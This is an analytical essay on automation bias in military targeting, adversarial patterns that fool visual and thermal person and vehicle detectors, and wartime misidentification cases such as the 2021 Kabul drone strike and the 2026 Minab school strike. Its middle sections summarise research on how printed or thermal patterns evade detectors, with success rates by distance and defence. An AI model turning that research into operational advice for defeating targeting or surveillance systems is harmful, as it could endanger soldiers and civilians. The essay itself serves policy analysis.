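Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) studied it in a simulated drone mission, first with 135 students in a laboratory and then with 423 Americans online.

Each participant visited 12 destinations and at each saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds apiece, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed. It had described itself as able to process such images but fallible, but it actually disagreed half the time regardless of the right answer. The participant answered again and chose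 whether to fire a missile. Participants did not learn during the task whether their answers were right.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

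The table shows the loss of accuracy only for the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. If accuracy stayed near its starting level in the other half, the overall loss was about nine percentage points in the laboratory and twelve online.

Participants had some reason to give way to the robot. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 per cent, so it made sense to follow any adviser they believed to be more reliable than that. Those who reversed their answers had initially been less confident, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Their mistake was to assume, without any evidence, that the robot was competent. Its appearance made little difference online, where people reversed 68 per cent of their answers when a humanoid robot disagreed and 65 per cent when a plain machine disagreed in a text box.

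Such deference could weaken a human check. Suppose that an officer reviews every case in the city where software flags 990 fighters and 990 civilians, and that his own judgement is correct for 80 per cent of each group. If he followed that judgement, he would reject 792 of the civilians and approve attacks on the other 198. If he gave way in two-thirds of his disagreements with the software, he would reject only 264 civilians and approve attacks on 726. He would also approve attacks on 924 of the fighters instead of 792. This example probably overstates the danger to civilians, because Holbrook and colleagues found that people were less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

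Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue from this that removing the officer would matter less than critics suppose. But even this deferential officer prevents attacks on 264 civilians, though he also lets 66 fighters escape. Whether an army should keep him depends on how he behaves with real software, which is right far more often than a coin toss.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a larger experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI, that was right or wrong at random. They changed their answer 23 per cent of the time.

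That figure is much lower than the ones in the table, but it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participants. If the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong, it contradicted about half of their answers. Assuming that almost nobody changed an answer when the adviser agreed, participants switched in nearly half of the disagreements. Some of those switches corrected mistakes, so the switching rate alone does not measure bias.

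People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. They had an estimated 25 per cent chance of changing their answer on an AI's advice, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. When Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as thoroughly trained and tested, participants followed a human slightly more often than an AI. They preferred the AI only when the adviser was described as still in training.

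### What volunteers can show about trained crews

Experiments like these can isolate the effect of advice because they randomize who receives which advice and when. They show that many people will defer to a machine without evidence that it works, but not how often a trained crew would do so. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they call for studies of people with relevant expertise. Their participants had to remember a symbol, whereas an analyst can look at the image again, ask a colleague or check the software's past record.

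Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can stand in for the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft, but one of their own results gives a reason for doubt. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers on an AI's advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Trained crews might therefore resist bad advice better than the average volunteer. However, harder rounds made people slightly more likely to change their answers, and combat is more stressful than a survey.

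Training does not remove automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can lead knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and their case studies include incidents in US Army and Navy air defence. Horowitz and Kahn recount two accidents in 2003 in which three people died. Faults in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to the accidents, as did the Army's habit of relying on the automatic settings. These cases show that trained crews can defer to a faulty machine, but they do not show how often this happens.

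People may not act in line with what they say about trusting machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted a robot's moral judgement, and none described following it blindly. But they were weighing moral choices, and people may trust their own judgement more on those than on a blurred image. They were also explaining their own decisions, and someone who has deferred to a machine may sincerely give another reason.

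Working with software can also make a checker less independent. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified items with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the help ended. An analyst who spent months approving a system's proposals might learn its mistakes, and his agreement would then add little evidence that a target was lawful.

One proposed safeguard is to make people think before they see the machine's advice. Holbrook's participants did this to some extent, since they could study the final photograph for as long as they liked and had to answer before the robot did. Most still changed their minds when it disagreed. An army could test whether its own crews do better by slipping cases with known answers into their ordinary work and counting how many of the software's errors they catch.

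## Experiments that deceive recognition systems

In most of the tests described so far, nobody was trying to fool the software. Other experiments test ways to fool it, usually with an adversarial pattern, which is a pattern or object designed to make a recognition system misclassify its input. Some of these patterns hide most people from a detector, but they often become much less effective with distance or when printed. Most of the experiments are about hiding a target, and few are about making a civilian look like one, although that error would kill civilians more directly.

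### Why a pattern can fool a network

Engineers train a neural network on labelled examples, but nothing in training makes it use the features a human observer would use. If some combination of edges and colours usually appears where there is a person, the network can learn to rely on that combination, even if it has little to do with the human body. This does little harm on ordinary images, where the combination and the body nearly always occur together, but an adversarial pattern can cause errors by making one appear without the other.

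Suppose a simplified detector adds up 1,000 weak cues and reports a person if the total is above zero. A photograph of a man scores 5. If someone could lower every cue by 0.01, the total would fall by 10, to minus 5, and the detector would report nobody. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.3. A printed pattern exploits the same weakness by changing a small part of the image a great deal instead.

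An adversarial pattern doesn't stop a viewer from seeing a man, perhaps one holding an odd picture. The evidence is still in the image, so better software could in principle use it. Civilian dress, by contrast, may leave nothing in the image to distinguish a fighter from a farmer.

Researchers usually use a copy of the detector to find such patterns. An enemy may not have a copy, but might capture a drone or guess that its makers started from public software.

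### The first patterns for people and aircraft

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) digitally added patterns to people whom a widely used detector had already found in photographs. The detector still found 87 per cent of them when the patterns were random, but only 26 per cent with the best adversarial pattern. The team also filmed people holding a printed version and judged that it worked quite well, but gave no success rate. The patterns did not work well against detectors with a completely different design.

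A year later, a Dutch team that included a defence ministry researcher tried the method on aircraft seen from above (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*). Their pattern covered about 1 per cent of the box around each plane. The detector's average precision was 94 per cent with a random pattern of that size and 38 per cent with the adversarial one. The team expected a printed pattern to have a similar effect on a real plane but had not tested one. They also cited an earlier experiment in which patterns made software label a military vessel as civilian.

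Human review does little to correct this kind of error because, as Adhikari and colleagues point out, software that fails to detect a plane will not forward it to the operator to approve or reject.

### The Marines' test

Eight US Marines defeated a detector without computing any pattern. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes the test, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story. DARPA, the American military's research agency, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach and touch the detector without being detected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, and another held a fir tree in front of him.

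The system had learned what people look like when they walk. A human sentry would have been suspicious of a moving cardboard box with laughter coming from inside, even without ever having seen anyone attack in one.

The story comes from a DARPA official's recollection, and eight attempts are too few to measure a detection rate. Even if the attempts had been independent, a system that normally caught up to 31 per cent of them could plausibly have missed all eight. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. With more varied training data, the system would probably have detected the somersaults and the box, but developers can only include the tricks they think of.

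### Infrared cameras and newer models

Infrared cameras record heat, so a pattern of printed colours may not affect them, but researchers can also design patterns that change how warm a person appears. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) reports simulations in which the detector missed people in ordinary clothing 5 per cent of the time, those with a random pattern 38 per cent, and those with a pattern designed to deceive it 86 per cent. The results were similar with two other sets of images.

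Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, tested an infrared pattern on real people and report a success rate of 92.59 per cent. Most earlier infrared patterns had to be adapted to a particular person, pose or scene, but this one did not. The method needs only the scores the detector produces, not knowledge of its internal workings. An army therefore could not rely on infrared alone to defeat adversarial patterns.

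Results for newer kinds of model vary widely. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested patterns on simulated vehicles seen from above. Against models that label every pixel in an image, the patterns raised the attack's success rate by up to 60 percentage points over a control of the same size. One of the models fooled finds whatever a user describes in words, and the attack worked with both descriptions tested. Against four ordinary object detectors, the gain was never more than 3 points. An attacker who does not know which model is in use therefore cannot count on a pattern working.

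One newer model, Swin-T, at first seemed almost immune to the attack, which succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time. After Shrestha and colleagues corrected problems in their method, the rate rose to 5.9 per cent, against 0.3 per cent for the control. That rate is still low, but the increase means that a manufacturer who reports a failed attack may have tested a weak attack rather than a robust model.

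### How much any covering would do

Covering part of a person or vehicle with any pattern makes it harder to recognise, so experiments need a random pattern for comparison. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) includes this comparison for a car detector. The table compares its digital result with those of three other digital or simulated experiments.

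| Experiment and measure | No pattern | Random pattern | Adversarial pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues, people found | 100% | 87% | 26% |
| Adhikari and colleagues, average precision for aircraft | 100% | 94% | 38% |
| *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, people found | 95% | 62% | 14% |
| Woo and Lee, average precision for cars | 56% | 20% | 6% |

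The figures of 100 per cent are true by definition, because those two teams counted everything the detector found without a pattern as correct. In the last experiment, the random pattern accounted for most of the effect. Shrestha and colleagues likewise found that, for ordinary detectors, between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success came from putting any object of that size on the vehicle. A success rate without such a control is therefore weak evidence that the pattern itself works. A fighter trying to hide may not care whether the pattern or the presence of an object helps him, but developers need a different remedy for each.

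### From the screen to the field

A pattern that a computer adds to a picture may work less well in the field, where printing changes its colours, the light and angle vary, and distance blurs fine detail. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), two detectors had average confidences of 0.96 and 0.98 without a pattern. With printed versions of digitally made patterns, the averages fell only to 0.88 and 0.93, and the detectors still found all the objects.

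Attacks worked better in a field test with real cars. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues filmed three cars from a building at a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. Their printed patterns cut the detector's average score for a car by 25 to 80 per cent, depending on the car, the light and the design. The design that had worked best on digital images of the street was the weaker one when tested on the street itself. The comparison was with uncovered cars, so some of the drop may have come from covering the cars at all, rather than from the patterns. Woo and Lee present the same field results, with the same numbers of video frames, so their paper does not count as a second field test.

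How well a pattern works depends heavily on distance. In simulation, one of Shrestha and colleagues' patterns succeeded in 69 per cent of cases at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but in 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres. Both figures come from three vehicles and fewer than 70 cases each, but the drop is large.

They also photographed printed patterns on two die-cast model vehicles, scaling the distances to match the simulated heights. None of the 21 trials succeeded. That is consistent with a true success rate of up to 13 per cent, and the simulation had predicted about 12 per cent. The trials therefore cannot show whether printing weakened the pattern. The team warns against treating 13 per cent as an upper limit for full-size vehicles outdoors.

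Tests on pedestrians mostly use cameras much closer to their subjects. *AdvSerial* (2026) used cameras mounted 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors, and found no significant difference in success between the two. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports consistently high success in 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. Even 20 successes out of 20 is consistent with a true success rate as low as 86 per cent, and conditions in war would vary more.

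*AdvScene* (2026) argues that making a pattern robust to printing and changes of viewpoint does not by itself solve the problem of evaluating it. It proposes keeping one pattern fixed and varying the viewing conditions in a reconstruction of a real scene.

These results suggest that a drone would be harder to fool with a printed pattern if it chose its target from 60 metres up rather than 20. But people also appear smaller in images taken from higher up, and detectors performed badly on small objects seen from the air in Liezenga and colleagues' tests, so people may be able to hide without a pattern.

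### Making a civilian look like a target

Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly point out that most of these experiments show software missing people it was meant to find. In the city where software flags 990 fighters and 990 civilians, suppose every fighter wore a pattern that cut the software's sensitivity from 99 to 26 per cent. The software would then flag only 260 fighters and still flag 990 civilians. Precision would fall from 50 to 21 per cent, but the number of civilians flagged would not rise unless the army lowered the threshold to find the fighters it was missing. The fighters who escaped might, however, go on to kill civilians.

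The opposite error, flagging civilians as combatants, puts more civilians in danger at once. If the software wrongly flagged 2 per cent of civilians instead of 1 per cent, it would flag another 990. An enemy might want this if civilian deaths would discredit the army, or if false targets would use up its weapons, as decoys do. It could also happen by accident if the network has learned cues that are unrelated to fighting and also appear on civilians' clothes or tools.

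A false target may also need to work for less time than a disguise. Suppose a weapon fires after a single detection and each frame is independent. A pattern that hides a fighter in 90 per cent of frames would have only a 4 per cent chance of keeping him hidden through 30 of them. A pattern that makes a civilian look like a fighter in 10 per cent of frames would have a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in the same 30 frames. Real frames are not independent, so the difference would be smaller, especially if the weapon needed several detections before firing.

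There is much less evidence on this direction of error. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hiding attacks from "appearing" attacks, which make software detect an object that is not there. Its description of earlier methods cites seven papers on hiding and one on appearing. Its own main results also concern hiding, and the appearing results are in a supplement. Even a successful appearing attack on a person detector would not show that a civilian could be made to look like a fighter, because such detectors put civilians and fighters in the same class.

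Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* reports that researchers got software to label an apple an iPod, and that others used an altered 35 mph sign to make a Tesla accelerate to 85 mph. It also describes a targeting demonstration by a military sensor company in October 2020. An executive said the algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles, but the video showed it marking a tree and a person walking in a car park as identical targets. This was an ordinary error, though of the more dangerous kind, since nobody had tried to deceive the software.

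Hiding people from recognition software can also endanger civilians if a weapon uses the software to check whether any are nearby. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote a United Nations report on data problems in autonomous systems, gave Popular Science the example of a reconnaissance drone that receives false data and rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. Soldiers who relied on that rating might have no time to check it. Similarly, a weapon designed to break off its attack when it detects civilians would continue if it failed to detect them.

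An officer who looked at the image could recognise many false targets, because a pattern that makes a network classify a farmer as a soldier seldom fools a person. Human review therefore helps more against false targets than against hidden ones, provided the officer trusts what he sees when the software disagrees.

### What defences achieve and what they cost

Zheng and colleagues compared 11 defences, using 94 patterns and 94,000 images. Many of the defences look for a suspicious area and remove it before the detector examines the rest of the image. Across 11 detectors, the average precision for people under hiding attacks was 31 per cent with no defence. The nine defences in the main comparison raised it to between 56 and 77 per cent, and NutNet performed best.

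The averages include some poor results. In their worst cases, NutNet's average precision was only 56 per cent and another defence's was 6 per cent. Natural-looking patterns are weaker attacks, since detectors with no defence reached an average precision of over 70 per cent against them. The defences did little to improve on that, with changes ranging from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 13.

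Training defences on attacks makes them more effective. Zheng and colleagues report an average gain of 15 percentage points after retraining defences on their larger collection of patterns. Against one attack that was not in the collection, the defence SAC improved from 4 to 71 per cent, but Adyolo improved only from 18 to 22 per cent. Attackers can also adapt, and attacks designed with knowledge of a defence got past many of the defences tested, including SAC.

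One defence that held up better, PAD, took about 30 seconds per image, far too slow for a drone in flight. In tests with printed patterns, it also tended to mistake people for patterns, which led the detector to make wrong predictions. On a weapon, such errors could mean failing to detect fighters, or civilians near a target.

Two of the defences have a mathematical guarantee that holds only if the number and size of the patterns stay within assumed limits. Against a single pattern on one common detector, they reached an average precision of about 69 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for NutNet, which has no guarantee.

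Another defence is to combine several sensors. Suppose a camera and a heat sensor each recognise 90 per cent of fighters and wrongly flag 1 per cent of civilians, and their errors are independent. The table shows the results of applying two possible rules to the city's 1,000 fighters and 99,000 civilians. The third column shows the results if every fighter carries a pattern that cuts the camera's sensitivity to 26 per cent but does not affect the heat sensor.

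| When the weapon treats someone as a target | Fighters flagged, no pattern | Fighters flagged, pattern against the camera | Civilians flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors agree | 810 | 234 | 10 |
| Either sensor is enough | 990 | 926 | 1,970 |

Requiring both sensors to agree protects civilians far better, and anyone trying to make a civilian look like a target would have to fool both. But a fighter can then escape by fooling only one. To catch him anyway, an army would have to accept nearly 200 times as many civilians among those flagged. Real sensors also make some of the same errors, and Hu and colleagues cite earlier work on patterns meant to affect visible-light and infrared detectors at the same time.

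Developers could also program a weapon not to classify anything that looks unlike its training data. Suppose this rule removed 60 per cent of the 990 civilians whom the original software wrongly flagged in the city, and 10 per cent of the 990 fighters. The weapon would then flag 396 civilians and 891 fighters. Its precision would rise from 50 to 69 per cent, but it would miss 99 more fighters. The benefit depends on whether the wrongly flagged civilians do look unlike the training data, which developers would have to measure.

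A weapon that does not attack anything it fails to recognise also gives fighters a new way to escape. They can make themselves unrecognisable, as the Marines did with a cardboard box, without having to pass for civilians.

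## Misidentification and disguise in the record of recent wars

Soldiers also mistake civilians for fighters, often when nobody is trying to deceive them. Their record matters because defenders of autonomous weapons ask only that a machine make fewer mistakes than the people it would replace. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, which has investigated many of its own strikes and had to release some of the files.

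### How often soldiers attack the wrong people

CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In these cases, soldiers hit the people they were aiming at but were wrong about who they were. Civilians' proximity to real targets therefore explains only part of the harm.

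On 15 May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Insurgents had attacked the post every day for a week. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung across the back. The commander approved an attack, which killed one girl and wounded four other children. The children had been cutting grass for their animals with sickles and were using their headscarves to carry it.

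Soldiers also misidentify friendly forces, even though those forces want to be recognised. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties. Near Basra, two American pilots saw something orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was the panel that marks friendly vehicles. A controller told them no friendly forces were near, so they decided the orange objects were rockets, which they had been expecting to find. They attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four.

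Iraqi troops were easier to tell from civilians than Afghan insurgents were. According to CNA, most Iraqi troops wore uniforms and stayed away from civilian areas. But the Fedayeen Saddam, a paramilitary force, fought without uniforms, and American soldiers again had trouble telling its fighters from civilians.

In its files on the later air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the Pentagon attributed much less of the harm to misidentification. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), published in The New York Times, analysed 216 cases in which the military accepted that a strike had probably harmed civilians. The newspaper also visited many of the sites and interviewed survivors.

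| Cause | Pentagon files: share of cases | Sites visited: share of incidents | Sites visited: share of deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians mistaken for fighters | 4% | 17% | Nearly a third |
| Civilians not noticed | About 20% | 37% | Nearly three-quarters |

The shares can overlap because a strike may have more than one cause. The sample on the ground was also small, as reporters found the exact place and witnesses in only 35 of the accepted cases. If the percentages refer to those cases, 17 per cent is six incidents, which is consistent with a true share of about 7 to 34 per cent. A few large strikes may also dominate the last column. In the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, American forces bombed houses where families were sheltering and, by the newspaper's count, killed more than 120 people. The military estimated that between 7 and 24 civilians were killed.

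These shares cannot be compared with software's false-positive rate because they don't account for the number of attacks. If misidentification caused 20 of 40 civilian deaths, its share would be half whether soldiers carried out 100 attacks or 10,000. Larry Lewis, who wrote the CNA report, recommended that governments compare how often autonomous and other weapons hit the wrong people. He argued that if autonomous weapons did so less often, using them might count as one of the feasible precautions that the law requires.

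A fair comparison would also measure the machine against soldiers who were doing the job well, because a machine that outperformed the NATO-led force in Afghanistan in 2008 might not outperform the same force in 2010. From 2009 the force made some decisions at the planning stage instead of during a firefight. Planners put snipers in place beforehand so that troops would need artillery less, and analysts studied what normal life in an area looked like. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions or the troops.

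### Eight hours above Kabul

An American drone strike on 29 August 2021 is a test of whether watching a person for longer prevents this kind of mistake. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at Kabul airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led U.S. Central Command (2021), said at a briefing that his forces had then received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in 36 hours, some of which conflicted. The reports repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, and other intelligence pointed to a compound that planners from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, appeared to be using.

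As many as six drones were watching the compound that morning. At 8.52 Zemari Ahmadi, an engineer for an American aid group, stopped there in a white Corolla, and the drones followed him for the next eight hours. The table draws on the general's timeline and on *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023). Khan obtained 66 pages of the command's investigation.

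| What the drones showed | How the military understood it | What reporters and later reviews found |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the car collect a bag at the compound | A meeting with ISIS-K | Ahmadi was fetching a laptop from his boss's home |
| The car makes many stops and men get in and out with bags | An "erratic route" to avoid cameras | He was driving colleagues to and from work |
| Men carefully load the boot | Explosives | He was taking water home |
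| Someone shuts a gate behind the car and someone runs across the courtyard | Accomplices at a staging point | He had arrived at a family house |
| A large fireball follows the missile strike | A bomb in the car | A propane tank had probably caught fire |

At about 11.20, while the men were unloading bags and jugs, a report arrived that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies in Kabul. The report was either wrong or about someone else, but it matched the drone footage.

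Ahmadi drove into the courtyard, about three kilometres from the airport, at 4.51 in the afternoon. One witness told investigators that, according to new intelligence, the attack was by then expected the next day, but the team was afraid of losing the car. The team fired two minutes after he arrived, partly because the car had stopped and the courtyard walls would shield people in the street. It had reported two men at the scene and no civilians. The missile killed three men and seven children. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an advocacy group, lists the youngest as two years old.

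Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians finds significant* that the Air Force's inspector general found evidence that children were at the site two minutes before the launch. According to Khan, children were also visible from a CIA drone just before impact, but the military's documents do not mention this.

The Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) attributes the civilian casualties to confirmation bias, mistakes in carrying out the strike and failures of communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to interpret new evidence as supporting it. It can turn a weak suspicion into a strong one. Suppose that an analyst starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that a driver is a bomber and then sees five ordinary acts, such as loading a heavy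 box. If bombers and aid workers do these things equally often, the probability should stay at 10 per cent. If the analyst instead treats each act as twice as likely to come from a bomber, and the five acts as independent, the analyst's estimate rises to 78 per cent. More footage of similar acts, interpreted in the same way, would raise it further.

The fear of disguise makes such a belief harder to correct. A bomber who wants to pass for an ordinary driver will behave like one, so an analyst who is watching from the air and expects disguise may not count ordinary behaviour, such as driving to work and back, as evidence of innocence.

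McKenzie insisted that the strike was not rushed, because the team had watched the car for eight hours. He also said that the team had no time to establish a pattern of life, meaning what people in a place normally do. Both statements can be true, because even eight hours of following a car does not show what its driver does on other days. A week of footage might have shown Ahmadi making the same trips before anyone had reason to suspect him.

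The original intelligence gave the analysts a roughly accurate description of the threat, but they applied it to the wrong man. The next day, attackers fired rockets at the airport from a white Toyota about 200 metres from the compound.

The inspector general found no violation of the law of war and warned against drawing wider conclusions from a "very unique" strike, but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that the strike raises questions about the methods behind the whole drone programme. Other cases support that view. In February 2010, a Predator drone followed vehicles in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours because its crew assumed the people in them were going to attack American troops. CNA reports that the vehicles changed direction several times, stopped to let the passengers pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres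 from the troops. Specialists watching the video told the drone's crew that the group included children, but the commanders on the ground never heard this. Helicopters then attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties.

In the files on Iraq and Syria, Khan found the same bias repeatedly. In Mosul in 2017, a coordinator looking for a dark, heavily armoured car bomb settled on a car that he saw as green and that had no visible armour. He identified the white car behind it as a second bomb. The first car was a blue Opel carrying a family fleeing the fighting, and the strike killed seven people. At the sites the newspaper visited, misidentification was as common in strikes planned well in advance as in hurried ones.

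More observation did correct one mistake, but only after the strike. In November 2016, American forces bombed a Syrian compound that they took for an explosives factory because they could see white bags there. Reviewers later compared six months of images and concluded that it was more likely a cotton gin, a facility that separates cotton fibre from seed. The reviewers were checking an earlier judgement, whereas the team watching Kabul was trying to stop an attack it already expected.

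### An outdated label in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and officials plan to withhold it until after the November midterms at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who took part and spoke anonymously for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

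They described a series of smaller failures. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and American intelligence still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that by about 2017 the school was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and a football pitch was visible a year later. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Before the attack, the administration wanted an overwhelming first day, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site.

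The software's role is less clear. Maven, a decision-support system, cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and the officials said that some staff relied on it too much. Those staff expected it to warn them about outdated intelligence, though the officials did not know why. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Nothing in these accounts suggests that an image classifier mistook the school for a barracks. People had mislabeled the building years earlier, and neither they nor the software corrected the error.

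### Soldiers dressed as civilians and medical staff

Nobody had disguised anything in Kabul or Minab. When fighters wear disguise, the evidence often comes from their enemies. In 2025, Ukrainian officers defending the eastern city of Pokrovsk reported that Russian soldiers were entering it in civilian clothes. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that follows the fighting daily, relayed such reports and described the practice as perfidy. It is uncertain how many soldiers did this and whether particular men used the clothes to attack or only to hide, which matters for the charge of perfidy.

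Some residents had stayed in the city. A drone's camera would have shown the same thing, a man in a jacket walking between damaged buildings, whether he was a soldier or a resident looking for water. A visible rifle or a meeting with uniformed troops could have identified a soldier, but he could have avoided both until he needed to fight.

The evidence is much better for an Israeli raid on the Ibn Sina hospital in Jenin, in the occupied West Bank, on 30 January 2024. Security cameras filmed about a dozen armed Israelis in the corridors, and news agencies published the footage. Some wore medical clothing and others dressed as Muslim women. One carried a rifle in one hand and a folded wheelchair in the other. They killed three Palestinian men.

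Israel said the three were militants hiding in the hospital and that one was planning an attack. The armed groups Hamas and Islamic Jihad claimed them as members. The hospital said one was a patient who could not walk, and independent experts appointed by the United Nations said the raiders' disguise appeared to amount to perfidy. The footage leaves little doubt about the disguise, so the dispute is about whether the raid was lawful.

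Software monitoring the entrance would probably have classified the team as staff and visitors until it drew its rifles. A weapon detector might then have recognised the attackers faster than a frightened nurse could. But if an army concluded from the raid that people in white coats might be soldiers, and lowered its threshold for classifying them as combatants, it would endanger real doctors.

### A medic through a drone's camera

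The law protects military medics, but they wear the same uniform and helmet as other soldiers and may legally carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients. A detector could therefore correctly identify a soldier with a rifle even though that soldier is a protected medic.

The distinctive sign is a red cross or red crescent, often on an armband. If a drone's camera produces an image 1,920 pixels wide that covers 100 metres of ground, each pixel represents about five centimetres. A cross ten centimetres wide then fills only about two pixels each way, too few to show its shape. In a thermal image of the same scene 640 pixels wide, the cross would span less than one pixel, and it would be at nearly the same temperature as the cloth around it anyway.

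Flying lower or zooming in would help the drone recognise a medic who was wearing the emblem, but some Ukrainian medics have told journalists that they cover it or leave it off because they believe Russian forces aim at it. Without the emblem, the drone would have to rely on behaviour. Kneeling beside a wounded man and dragging him to cover are good signs of medical work, but ordinary soldiers also do these things for their comrades, and a medic on his way to a casualty would not yet be doing them.

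CNA reports that Iraqi forces misused protected symbols such as the Red Crescent in 2003. Even perfect recognition of these symbols would not show which ones were genuine.

### Raised hands and wooden rocket launchers

In November 2022, videos from the village of Makiivka, in eastern Ukraine, showed Russian soldiers coming out of a building one by one and lying face down in front of Ukrainian troops. The last man out appeared to open fire. Later aerial footage showed the bodies of at least 11 men. Russia accused Ukraine of executing prisoners, while Ukrainian officials said the Russians had feigned surrender. The videos do not show how the men on the ground died, or whether they knew what the last man was going to do.

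The men on the ground were giving one of the clearest signals of surrender a camera could detect. Software that recognised it should have classified them as protected and the gunman as a fighter. That would have been correct even if he had planned the attack with some of them, unless those men also resumed fighting. The case supports the argument that a drone can safely hold its fire when a soldier cannot, but that advantage disappears once soldiers have to walk up and take the prisoners.

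Decoys exploit recognition in the opposite way, by giving the enemy a false target to find. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that Ukraine had built wooden copies of American rocket launchers and that these had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The figure came from Ukrainian officials, who had an interest in making the decoys sound effective, and outsiders cannot easily establish what a missile was aimed at.

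A good decoy of a launcher has the same outline and colours as a real one on a drone's camera, so a detector that gives it a high score is working as designed. A thermal camera might show that the decoy has a cold engine, but a parked launcher can have one too. Russian operators watching drone video also seem to have mistaken decoys for launchers. Such decoys are a lawful ruse, and where no civilians are nearby, the attacker only wastes a missile. Civilians are in greater danger when a weapon meant for military vehicles attacks a civilian vehicle that resembles one, such as a lorry carrying pipes.

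### Which mistakes a machine might have avoided

Fear contributed to the attack in Kunar, where soldiers who had come under fire all week expected more. A drone could have waited to see what the four people on the ridge did next. The cautious weapon described earlier, which attacks only people who point weapons at its own side or at civilians, would probably have spared the girls with sickles and the driver in Kabul. But it would also have let a real car bomb through, because a man driving one to an airport does not point a weapon at anyone.

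The Uruzgan strike supports using machines for the narrower task of detecting children. The specialists watching the video had to pass their warning about children through the drone's crew, whose messages to the ground were more aggressive than their own. Software could have sent the same warning to everyone at once, without needing any power to fire.

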